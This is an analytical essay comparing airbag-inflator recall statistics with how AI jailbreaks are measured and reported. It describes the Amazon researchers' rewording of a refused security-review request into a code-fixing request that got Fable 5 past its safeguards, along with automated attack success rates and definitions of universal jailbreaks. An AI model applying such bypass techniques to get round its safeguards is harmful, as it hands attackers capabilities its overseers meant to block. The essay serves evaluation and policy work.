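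Neither figure is precise. In 2023 NHTSA had estimated that 2.6 million of the inflators had deployed, a rupture rate of one in 371,429. A year later its estimated rate had almost doubled, although no more inflators had ruptured, because it had improved its assumptions about how often air bags deploy and how long cars stay on the road. Seven ruptures are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the deployment count is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 480,000 to one in 94,000.

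The same choice arises with jailbreaks. A developer could divide the number of successful jailbreaks by all conversations with its model and get a tiny rate. But most users never try to get past the safeguards, so counting their conversations is like counting the inflators that never deployed.

### How severity made up for a low rate

NHTSA expected more ruptures, but it left the projections of how many to a separate statistical report rather than including them in its decision. It maintained that it had not strictly needed statistics. Several commenters argued that the expected number was too small to make the risk unreasonable. NHTSA replied that even a "negligible" number of future ruptures was too many when a likely result was severe injury or death. It relied on a 1977 decision in which the D.C. Circuit took a similar view of General Motors carburettors that could cause engine fires.

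The agency considers how often a fault occurs, how severe it is, and whether anyone can detect it in time. A severe fault that gives no warning can justify a recall at a lower failure rate than a mild or obvious one. Inflators are an extreme case on both counts. Every known rupture in the United States had injured at least one person, and ARC's engineers had given this kind of rupture the highest severity score, ten out of ten. Neither the driver nor a mechanic can tell beforehand which inflator will burst.

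Taken alone, this reasoning would let NHTSA recall almost anything that matters to safety, because every mass-produced part fails occasionally and any chance of a fatal failure would count as unreasonable. The agency replied that some parts, such as tyres and brake linings, are bound to wear out, whereas the industry designs inflators never to rupture. That argument would be weak if inflators from every manufacturer ruptured now and then despite the design, so NHTSA also looked at how other inflators had performed.

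### Comparing ARC with its peers

Since 2015, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report every suspected rupture on the road. By July 2024 it had 18 reports of confirmed ruptures in comparable positions in the car, not counting inflators made by ARC or by Takata, a Japanese manufacturer whose defective inflators were already under a vast recall. Ten had happened abroad, where the agency did not know enough about how many inflators were in use. Six of the remaining eight involved substandard or imitation parts. Some of these were presumably DTN inflators, since NHTSA had heard of five DTN ruptures by then. Another inflator had scratches that looked like tool marks, and its manufacturer and the carmaker disagreed about whether it had ruptured. That left one rupture to compare with ARC's seven.

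Each exclusion is defensible, but they all made ARC look worse. NHTSA also compared numbers of ruptures without saying how many inflators the other companies had made. If ARC had supplied seven-eighths of the inflators in the comparison, we would expect a ratio of seven ruptures to one even if all the inflators were equally likely to rupture. ARC's real share was presumably much smaller, so the comparison probably is evidence against it, though weaker evidence than it appears from the raw numbers.

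A regulator can distinguish a defect from ordinary imperfection by comparing a product with its peers. ARC's failure rate was low, but other manufacturers' near-perfect performance showed that it could have been lower. Other developers' models have jailbreaks too, so an AI regulator would need to show that one model's safeguards fail more easily than its competitors' do, or that their failure has worse results.

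### Why 918 clean tests settled so little

Early in the investigation, some of the manufacturers collected 918 of the inflators from salvage yards and set them off, and none ruptured. Several commenters took this as evidence that there was no defect.

A simple piece of statistics, the "rule of three", shows how little such a result can prove. Suppose that each inflator has a probability *p* of rupturing. The chance that *n* inflators all deploy normally is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance equal to 5%:

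(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If *n* trials produce no failures, then the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level.

For 918 inflators, 3/*n* is about 0.33%, or one in 306, so the clean result makes a higher failure rate unlikely. NHTSA estimated a rate of one in 192,829. At that rate, all 918 inflators would deploy normally more than 99% of the time, so the manufacturers would almost certainly have got the same result whether NHTSA was right or wrong. They would have needed about 580,000 clean deployments to rule out the agency's estimate.

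Even a much worse product could have passed. Takata reported in 2016 that 660 of about 245,000 inflators it had tested had ruptured, or 0.27%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no ruptures in 918 tests would still be about one in twelve. Blomquist, in an expert report on Takata's inflators, warned that testing a small number is inconclusive when the rupture rate is below 1%.

NHTSA instead objected that the 918 inflators were not typical. Most dated from 2001 to 2004, and all came from Chrysler, Kia and GM vehicles. This criticism is fair, but even a representative sample of that size would have been hundreds of times too small.

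In the salvage-yard programme, X-rays and scans did show debris intruding on the exit hole in seven of the 918 inflators, but all seven deployed normally. NHTSA stressed that the debris existed in cars on the road, while the manufacturers could point out that it usually did no harm. Both points are true, and both are consistent with a fault that occurs only when several things go wrong together.

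The rule of three also limits what a developer can claim from a round of red-teaming that finds no failures. The problem is worse there because the rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the product will meet, and attackers don't choose their prompts at random. They keep looking for one that works and can then reuse it.

### Why the ARC recall stalled

In December 2024 NHTSA dropped its push for an immediate recall and announced further investigation. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall* reports that car manufacturers had pointed to differences in inflators between vehicles and in manufacturing processes between plants. NHTSA accepted that these differences might affect "the appropriate scope of any recall", but it did not say that one in 192,829 was an acceptable failure rate.

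The details of the seven ruptures give the manufacturers' argument some support. Five of the inflators came from a single plant in Reynosa, Mexico, and the other two from Knoxville. Three were in Chevrolet Traverses. The ruptures in the United States involved vehicles from only four of the thirteen manufacturers. This clustering might mean that some of the 51 million inflators were much more dangerous than others.

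A manufacturer's record of no ruptures might also be chance. If its inflators had deployed 100,000 times without a rupture, it could say only that their failure rate was probably below about one in 33,000, which is not low enough to show that they were safer than average. NHTSA had argued that the manufacturers should have to identify a safer group if there was one, and that none of them had done so. Seven failures were too few for either side to show which inflators had the fault and which did not.

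NHTSA seems to have had enough failures to show that some of ARC's inflators were dangerous, but not enough to persuade itself that all of them were. After the DTN order in 2026, Sidley still described the ARC case as pending, almost eleven years after the investigation began. Scope was less of a problem with DTN's inflators, because they were a narrow group of parts with a common marking and nobody had shown that any of them had worked in a crash.

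### When one failure, or none, was enough

Before NHTSA asked for the big recall in 2023, car manufacturers had recalled ARC inflators in small numbers after single failures. BMW recalled 36 vehicles after one inflator ruptured in a factory test and others from the same batch turned out to have reached customers. Ford recalled 650 after an "abnormal deployment" in another test. Other recalls of single production batches ranged from 74 replacement air bags to 2,687 vehicles. NHTSA pointed out that BMW, GM and Volkswagen had each acted after one rupture without identifying its cause.

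A single failure was good evidence for recalls of this size. Whatever went wrong with one inflator might well have gone wrong with others from the same shift on the same production line, and replacing a few thousand parts costs a large company little. But one rupture was much weaker evidence about inflators from other years and plants. The small recalls also missed some inflators that later ruptured. After the seventh rupture, GM stopped recalling by batch and recalled four model years of three models.

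One failure has occasionally led to a broader recall. NHTSA found only one comparable rupture among ARC's competitors. It was fatal, and the manufacturer agreed to recall every model year of the models that used that type of inflator. Because the manufacturer chose to do this, NHTSA did not have to show that one failure was enough to force a recall.

In November 2026 Honda recalled 810,592 vehicles without knowing of any ruptures in their airbag inflators, according to Inquisitr's *Honda and Toyota recall more than 1.1 million U.S. vehicles* (2026). The inflators, made by Takata, contained a drying agent meant to protect the propellant from moisture, but Honda's long-term monitoring had found signs that the propellant was breaking down in some regions. Explosions of Takata inflators had already killed 28 people in the United States, so Honda had a good idea of what would happen if it waited.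 Toyota recalled another 314,029 vehicles that month, also with no known ruptures in their inflators.

There is no minimum number of failures for a recall. Honda acted without any failures because it had physical evidence of a fault known to kill, while NHTSA was unsure how far to go with ARC after seven. A jailbreak report is in one respect stronger evidence than a report of one burst inflator, because all users of Fable 5 reached the same model behind the same safeguards. A technique that worked for Amazon's researchers would probably have worked for others, and nobody needed to find out which batch was affected.

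The June report had weaker evidence of severity than the inflator case. NHTSA could act on a very low failure rate because nobody disputed how badly a ruptured inflator injures a driver. Amazon's researchers had obtained some software vulnerabilities and one piece of exploit code, but Anthropic denied that these gave an attacker anything new. A regulator cannot use severity to make up for thin evidence of frequency when the severity is itself in doubt.

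NHTSA did not propose switching off ARC's air bags while owners waited for replacements, even though the harm was certain and severe. It estimates that air bags saved more than 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, and an inflator that ruptures once in 192,829 deployments is far more likely to protect a driver than to kill one.

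## Can a reported jailbreak be reproduced, and how often does it work?

NHTSA could estimate a failure rate for the ARC inflators because each inflator deploys once and either ruptures or doesn't. A jailbreak has no single success rate. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that is refused on one run can get a full answer on the next, and an attacker who fails can try again within seconds. The developer can also change the safeguards at any time, making earlier measurements out of date. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

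A regulator who hears that a jailbreak "works" needs to know how many times the researchers tried it, on which version of the model, and what they counted as a success.

### Three ways to count successes

Researchers measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, but they use the term for several different things. The rate per attempt is the share of individual tries that succeed. The rate per request is the share of forbidden requests that the jailbreak gets the model to answer, and it depends on how many tries each request gets. The rate within *k* tries is the rate per request when each request gets *k* tries and counts as answered if at least one succeeds.

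Suppose researchers try 100 forbidden requests ten times each, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 of the requests. The success rate is 5% per attempt and 20% per request within ten tries. A headline could correctly use either figure.

Retries can turn a low rate into a high one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

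1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a jailbreak works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and 98% after 392. A safeguard that stops 99 attempts in 100 may therefore do little against somebody who can automate the attempts.

The formula can also make a jailbreak look worse than it is. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again. A developer who notices hundreds of failed attempts can also close the account. Furthermore, the same average success rate can describe very different jailbreaks. An average of 1% across 100 requests could mean that each request has a 1% chance per attempt, in which case about 63 of them will get an answer within 100 tries each. It could also mean that one request always works and the other 99 never do, in which case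 retrying will not get any more of them answered.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft that showed the effect of such differences. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, under 49 settings, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the output more random, because more requests went from practically no chance of an answer to a small one.

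### What one success proves

A report that shows one success proves that the jailbreak can work. It says very little about how often. To find the lowest success rate still reasonably compatible with *n* successes in *n* tries, set the chance of that result equal to 2.5%:

*p*^*n* = 0.025

The usual 95% interval leaves 2.5% beyond each end. (The rule of three used 5% because a run without failures leaves only an upper limit to find.) One success in one try gives a lower limit of 2.5%, so the jailbreak might work only once in 40 attempts, and the claim about frequency is nearly empty. If nine more runs of the same prompt also succeed, the lower limit rises to 69% and the claim becomes fairly strong. Those runs might take a few minutes.

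Even the 2.5% assumes that the researchers tried only once. If they tried 100 times and reported the one success, the interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Someone who sees only the successful transcript cannot tell which of these happened, so the report should include the failed attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be useful as an "existence proof", without any measurement. Showing that a jailbreak exists is enough for a developer who wants to find and fix a weakness, but it is less useful to a regulator, since every model has some jailbreak.

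### Rates that only look comparable

Published success rates often come from tests that allowed different numbers of tries. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an established one scored 31%. The new method was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the established one was scored on a single answer, produced after 500 steps of refining the prompt. The gap may have come from the extra tries rather than a better method.

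They also tested whether simply repeating a request could work without a jailbreak. They put 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study to Llama 2 fifty times each, using a setting that made its answers highly random. The model answered 83% of them at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a jailbreak that works only slightly better than repeating the request is hardly evidence of a new danger.

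Some of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. Harmless answers inside Fable 5's safety margin can inflate a success rate in the same way.

The success rate of attacks on Fable 5 depended heavily on the method. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on the model for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, using 7,826 harmful requests across ten kinds of harm. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, worked in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. Rewording the request persuasively worked in 0.42% of attempts. A search in which another AI model kept rewriting the prompt in response to Fable 5's replies worked in 5.02%, more than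 a hundred times as often as the fixed disguises. But each attempt in that search was a series of prompts, so the 5.02% is closer to a success rate within *k* tries than to a rate per prompt. The rates also varied by subject and were near zero for writing exploits.

A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. With the two attack methods that Franco used against both models, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Part of the increase may be due to a newer attacking model, which Franco used only against Fable 5.1.

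Safeguards can also change while the model keeps its name. Anthropic reported on 30 June that its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, so a success rate that Amazon measured in early June would no longer have applied by July. Anthropic did not say how many cases it tested. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 300 tests without a failure to be confident that the block rate was above 99%. An attacker could also keep trying until the classifier missed an attempt, although Anthropic says the answers that get through lack the detail to help with an attack.

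### Who decides that an answer is harmful

Each of these rates depends on how someone chose to define success. *JailMeter* (2026) compares the common criteria and describes them as highly inconsistent. Some studies search the answer for typical refusal phrases and count a success if they find none. Most large studies now use another AI model to judge the answers, because having people read thousands of them is too slow and expensive.

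The choice of AI judge can change the measured rate of compliance by a factor of 25. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) combined 100 harmful requests with nine known types of jailbreak and collected one model's 900 answers. Eight AI judges then classified the same answers under the same written instructions. By one judge's labels, the model complied with 1.0% of the prompts, and by another's, 24.8%. The three smallest judges tended to label harmful answers as evasive, especially when the harmful material appeared in a story or a historical account. The rates from the other five still ranged from 12.2% to 24.8%.

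A judge can look reliable overall and still miss every successful jailbreak. On 900 answers from a second model, one of the small judges found no compliance, while the strictest judge found 179 cases. The small judge still agreed with Bin Safi's reference judge on 78% of the answers, because most were obvious refusals that any judge would recognise.

Judges also make mistakes in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four AI judges with 6,642 human labels. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, one widely used judge correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. The sample was hard because it contained only answers that an earlier AI judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The human labellers ignored whether the harmful instructions would work.

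Retries increase these mistakes as well as the real successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the formula above gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tries. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on mass repetition appeared most successful, but came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Errors that differ between models can create a difference in safety where none exists. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The reported rate will then average:

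*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally vulnerable models. Jailbreaks succeed 50% of the time on each, and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge counts 76% of successful jailbreaks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, it counts 90% of successful jailbreaks and 30% of failed ones as successes, so the reported rate is 60%. A regulator comparing the reported rates would wrongly conclude that the second model was less safe.

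Using several judges helps somewhat. Franco counted a success only if at least four out of five AI judges from different companies agreed. This panel threw out about 40% of the apparent successes from the automated search against Fable 5. The judges differed widely in strictness, with one rating 20% of the disputed answers harmful and another 66.5%. But agreement alone is not proof, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges sometimes agree almost unanimously on a verdict that contradicts the human labels.

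A regulator also can't assume that an AI judge will apply the regulator's definition of harm. In tests covering five languages, *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that judges mostly kept to the safety boundary they had learned, even when instructed to use a different one. People would therefore have to check at least a sample of the answers that matter most.

### Answers that only look dangerous

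A model can respond to a jailbreak attempt with a detailed, confident answer that is wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers in which models gave deliberately false instructions instead of refusing. Five existing methods for judging jailbreaks counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful.

Their method splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, and checks whether the steps come in a workable order. They applied it to samples of answers that four public collections had labelled as successes, and in three of the collections it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sample. But it also accepted 42% of the deliberately false answers. Jailbreaking can also make a model less competent. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports drops in accuracy of up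 to 92% on mathematics.

Wu and colleagues point out that a wrong answer is still a failure of the model's policy, because the model should have refused. A developer would want to know about that failure, but for a regulator considering withdrawing the model, it matters much more whether the instructions work. Software is easier to check than chemistry, because a tester can run the code on an isolated computer.

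### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon's researchers circulated their report privately. The fullest public description of it comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

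According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, Fable 5 produced repairs. The researchers then used what she called a "multistep and manual process" to turn the output into scripts for testing those repairs.

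The researchers knew where the planted flaws were, so they could check whether the model had found them without relying on an AI judge. Using planted flaws also made it less likely that the model was only remembering a published one. But the tests could not show whether the technique would uncover unknown flaws in real software. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

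It is less clear how much of the work the model did. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris describes test scripts that people could turn into such code with further steps. The two accounts may describe the same thing, since a common way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw. But a model that writes a working exploit would be much more useful to an attacker than one whose output an expert must spend a day turning into an exploit. Neither account gives the hours of manual work, the number of attempts or the success rate.

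Few people seem to have read the report before the order. Anthropic and Moussouris had, and Axios reports that Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share it. It is unclear whether the other companies that called the government had seen it. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, it is also unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, and she opposed the export controls, so she was not neutral. Kahn also repeats an Axios report that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made the dispute worse. Her politics don't affect whether the prompts worked. A second team could have settled that by running them. Instead, the public had to choose between her reading of the report and the officials'.

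### A bypass or ordinary defensive work?

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak by the usual definition. Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws but revealed them when the researchers reworded the task. Moussouris herself told the Washington Examiner that they "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in somebody else's code, as Kahn notes. Officials also had reason to worry about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

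Moussouris nevertheless argued that this was "not a guardrail bypass" in any sense that should worry a government. Programmers need to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and the researchers had asked Fable 5 to help with that. Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals had signed the open letter against the controls by 15 June. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they doubted that the findings counted as offensive capabilities. Most of them had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about how defenders work than about what the researchers found.

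Anthropic's later account falls between these positions. The company accepted that the technique had bypassed its safeguards, but called the result a "borderline case" in which Fable 5 did routine defensive work that the safety margin should have blocked. Its tests of other models support this description, but they are evidence about what the jailbreak added rather than whether it worked.

The two sides were using different criteria for success. If the transcripts showed Fable 5 repairing ten flawed programs out of ten after refusing to review them, an official who counted every answer that the safeguards should have blocked would report a 100% success rate. Anthropic, counting only answers that gave an attacker meaningful help, might report 0%. More trials would not resolve that disagreement. The official's criterion is the right one for deciding whether a safeguard needs repair, but a regulator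 who wants to withdraw the model should have to meet a standard closer to Anthropic's.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about whether it could be fixed, since within three weeks Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique, but she was right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Moussouris later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

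### What a report should contain

A report has to state the exact model, the date and settings of each test, and whether the researchers used a public app, a programming interface or a partner's special access. For Fable 5, it must also show which model wrote each answer, because Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests.

Full transcripts should come next, including the refusals and every step a person carried out by hand. Screenshots and summaries leave out the information missing in June, such as who wrote the exploit code. If the result is a program, the report should include it and explain how to run it safely.

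Researchers who report a jailbreak should state how many attempts they made, how they decided when to stop, and how many attempts failed. They should also make the original request, without the jailbreak, the same number of times. If the plain request succeeds nearly as often, the jailbreak adds little.

They need to write down what counts as a success, preferably before looking at the results, and say who applied that rule. Bin Safi proposes eight disclosures for published studies, including the exact instructions to the judge, the number of answers in each category, and any human checks. Two of these would have been especially useful in June: a rule for answers that neither refuse nor provide anything harmful, and separate rates for answers that didn't refuse and those that actually complied.

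Finally, somebody independent of both the researchers and the developer should repeat the test. A tester can rerun a prompt in minutes, whereas engineers struggled to reproduce the fault in ARC's inflators. Ten successes in ten independent runs would establish a rate of at least 69% under those conditions. Ten failures would not refute the report, since the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The developer would have to keep the old safeguards available for testing after fixing the problem. Anthropic evidently did this in June, since it says CAISI tested both the old and new versions.

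Attackers can also follow a complete jailbreak report, so researchers should not publish all of it. Bin Safi released the labels and judging instructions but restricted access to the models' answers. Researchers could likewise send the full jailbreak report to the developer and the regulator, and publish only a summary of the method and results.

### Where researchers can send one

Security researchers report software flaws privately to the company responsible, with steps for reproducing them, and usually publish only after the company has had time to repair them. Many companies pay for valid reports through bug bounties. In July 2026 the White House launched a federal clearinghouse that, according to Moussouris, validates vulnerability reports and helps decide which flaws to repair first. It covers open-source software and critical infrastructure, so it may not cover jailbreaks of commercial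 AI models.

After the June dispute, Anthropic set up its own channel for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing.

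These arrangements should get jailbreaks fixed faster, but they would not reliably produce the evidence a regulator needs. A bounty hunter has to show that an attack works and has little reason to record failed attempts or measure how often it succeeds. Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are "significant" enough to pass on, although it has an obvious interest in the decision. Its promise to pass them on is also voluntary, whereas a car manufacturer has a duty to report safety defects. Nothing stops a well-connected researcher from going straight to senior officials, as Amazon's chief executive did. A regulator could address most of these problems by requiring the same complete file to go to the developer and CAISI at the same time, and by having CAISI rerun the test before anyone relied on it to withdraw a model.

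## What does it mean to call a jailbreak universal?

Anthropic's main defence in June was that Amazon's researchers had found a narrow jailbreak rather than a universal one. Everyone in the dispute seems to have accepted that a universal jailbreak would be worse. But organisations that test AI models define "universal" differently, so the same technique can be universal by one definition and narrow by another.

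### The same words or the same harm

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unblocks "an entire class" of harmful behaviours. That class can be limited to a single subject. In its June statement about Fable 5, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", so the method would not also have to work on questions about biological weapons.

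CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly requires the jailbreak to succeed across many prohibited requests "without needing to be redesigned for each one".

These definitions can classify a technique like Amazon's in opposite ways. Suppose a model refuses to search programs for security flaws but reveals the flaws when a user asks it to fix the code. If the same wording works on 100 programs, the attacker gets 100 answers that the safeguards should have blocked. CNAS says that a non-universal jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts, so on a literal reading this one is universal. Under Anthropic's definition it is narrow, because the attacker has obtained only one behaviour and is no closer to getting help with ransomware or with breaking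 into a company's network.

Anthropic's definition gives the better answer here, because 100 variations on one task do not make the attacker much more versatile. Elsewhere in the same article, CNAS avoids the problem by proposing to grade universality in steps, from a single prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. The example would fall somewhere in the middle of that scale.

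But the wording of the prompt does affect how far a jailbreak can spread. An expert might be able to get a model to help with any cyberattack, but only by spending a day adapting the same basic approach to each request. Anthropic could reasonably call that universal, but OpenAI could not, because the expert has to redesign the attack every time. A regulator should worry both about how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on and about whether it works without being adapted, but a jailbreak that anyone can copy and paste will reach many more people than one that needs a skilled operator.

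UK AISI adds the condition that a universal jailbreak must let users carry out harmful processes requiring many interactions with the model. Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks there, gives this definition in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* and contrasts it with getting a model to say something toxic once. He has in mind a "recipe" that keeps producing harmful, accurate information for as long as the attacker needs it.

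### Eight questions and a pass mark

Testers cannot try every prohibited request, so they choose a fixed set and decide how many a jailbreak must get the model to answer before they call it universal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers in a bounty programme looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. An AI model wrote a marking scheme for each question, and further AI checks counted how many of the scheme's points an answer covered. An answer passed if it covered at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards.

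Anthropic used this test for its January result. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, nobody found an attack that succeeded on all eight questions. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, succeeded on more than five.

In a footnote to the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues define universal jailbreaks more loosely, as strategies that consistently work on "a majority of target queries" in a domain. Six or seven questions out of eight is a majority, so the testers had probably found a universal jailbreak under this definition, even though they hadn't reached the pass mark.

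*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. By this definition, an attack that got answers to seven of Anthropic's eight questions would qualify, but one that got answers to six, exactly three quarters, would not.

A developer can defend any of these thresholds, but the stricter the threshold, the less reassuring it is that no attack met it. A regulator who reads that testers found no universal jailbreak should ask how close the best attack came.

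Eight questions are also too few to measure breadth precisely. If testers drew them at random from a much larger set, an attack that worked on all eight would probably work on at least 63% of that set, using the same 95% interval as before. An attack that worked on six could work on 35% to 97% of it. In practice, the testers know the questions and can tune an attack to them, so even one that works on all eight might fail on a ninth. A regulator could check by trying the attack on several dozen requests that its inventor had not seen.

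The subject a jailbreak is tested on can matter more than the pass mark. Davies says his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Developers put most of their effort into safeguards for a few dangerous subjects, so a developer can accurately report strong safeguards while users post offensive answers from the same model.

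### One answer or a whole attack

A person planning a cyberattack usually needs more than one answer. They may need the model to examine a system, write code, run it, see what went wrong and try again. CNAS treats this as a separate property, which it calls depth. A jailbreak may work for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or for a long task that the model carries out largely by itself.

Long tasks give safeguards more chances to intervene. If each step of a 20-step task has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). An attacker who can retry blocked steps will do much better, so a fair test has to allow for retries.

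In Anthropic's automated tests of Fable 5, according to SC Media, the attacker had up to 400 turns to complete an offensive task and could go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker succeeded in 5.4% of cases against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against the older Opus 4.8. When the attacker didn't try to evade the safeguards, they blocked every offensive task in the test. Anthropic said that most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

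The Decoder reports that in April, UK AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. This jailbreak was both broad and deep, and would count as universal within cybersecurity under any of the definitions above. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

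UK AISI's results for Fable 5 are harder to classify. CNAS, citing Anthropic's technical report, says that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. But Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the jailbreak worked over many steps but only for some kinds of cyberattack. A regulator would need to know which kinds. Officials who read only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak might not have guessed that a government team had made such quick progress.

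### What 1,736 hours without a success can show

The rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's January test. If testers have the same chance of success in every hour and find no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,736, or about one per 580 hours.

One attacker working full time would need more than three months to put in 580 hours, but that is a short time for a product with hundreds of millions of users. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, 1,000 people who each spent six hours attacking the model would find about ten. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that it is.

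If we also count the attack that answered most of the questions, the upper limit becomes about one per 370 hours.

The assumption of a constant hourly chance is also doubtful. On an earlier version of the classifiers, one universal jailbreak took 100 hours to discover. If 80 people had shared the 1,736 hours equally, each would have had about 22, too few to find an attack that needed 100. The total is hard to interpret without the number of testers and the longest time any of them spent. Anthropic also estimated the hours from records of when testers were sending prompts, so it may not have counted time they spent thinking away from the keyboard.

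The figures are also weak evidence that the new classifiers were better than the old ones. Testers of the previous generation found four attacks that passed on all eight questions in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 such attacks on average, and the old system would have had about a 32% chance of matching the new system's result of none. The count of attacks that got answers to more than five questions is somewhat better evidence. There were 13 for the old system and one for the new, compared with the 3.7 expected at the old rate. Even at that rate, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The test questions and the bounty also changed, which makes the comparison rougher.

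A larger problem is that these limits apply only to attackers like the testers. Anthropic ran a similar bounty on an intermediate version of its classifiers, and in 569,000 attempts nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though Cunningham and colleagues note in another footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. By the rule of three, the bounty result was strong evidence that ordinary bounty hunters would find such an attack less than once in 190,000 attempts, but it did not show what experts could do.

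The gap between 1,736 hours for Anthropic and six hours for GPT-5.5 is less informative than it looks. UK AISI's specialists attacked OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, while Anthropic's bounty hunters attacked safeguards against weapons of mass destruction on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The January result is therefore not evidence about the cybersecurity safeguards that Amazon's researchers got past in June.

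### Measuring effort in money and computing

The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so how long an attack takes is more useful to know than whether one exists. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

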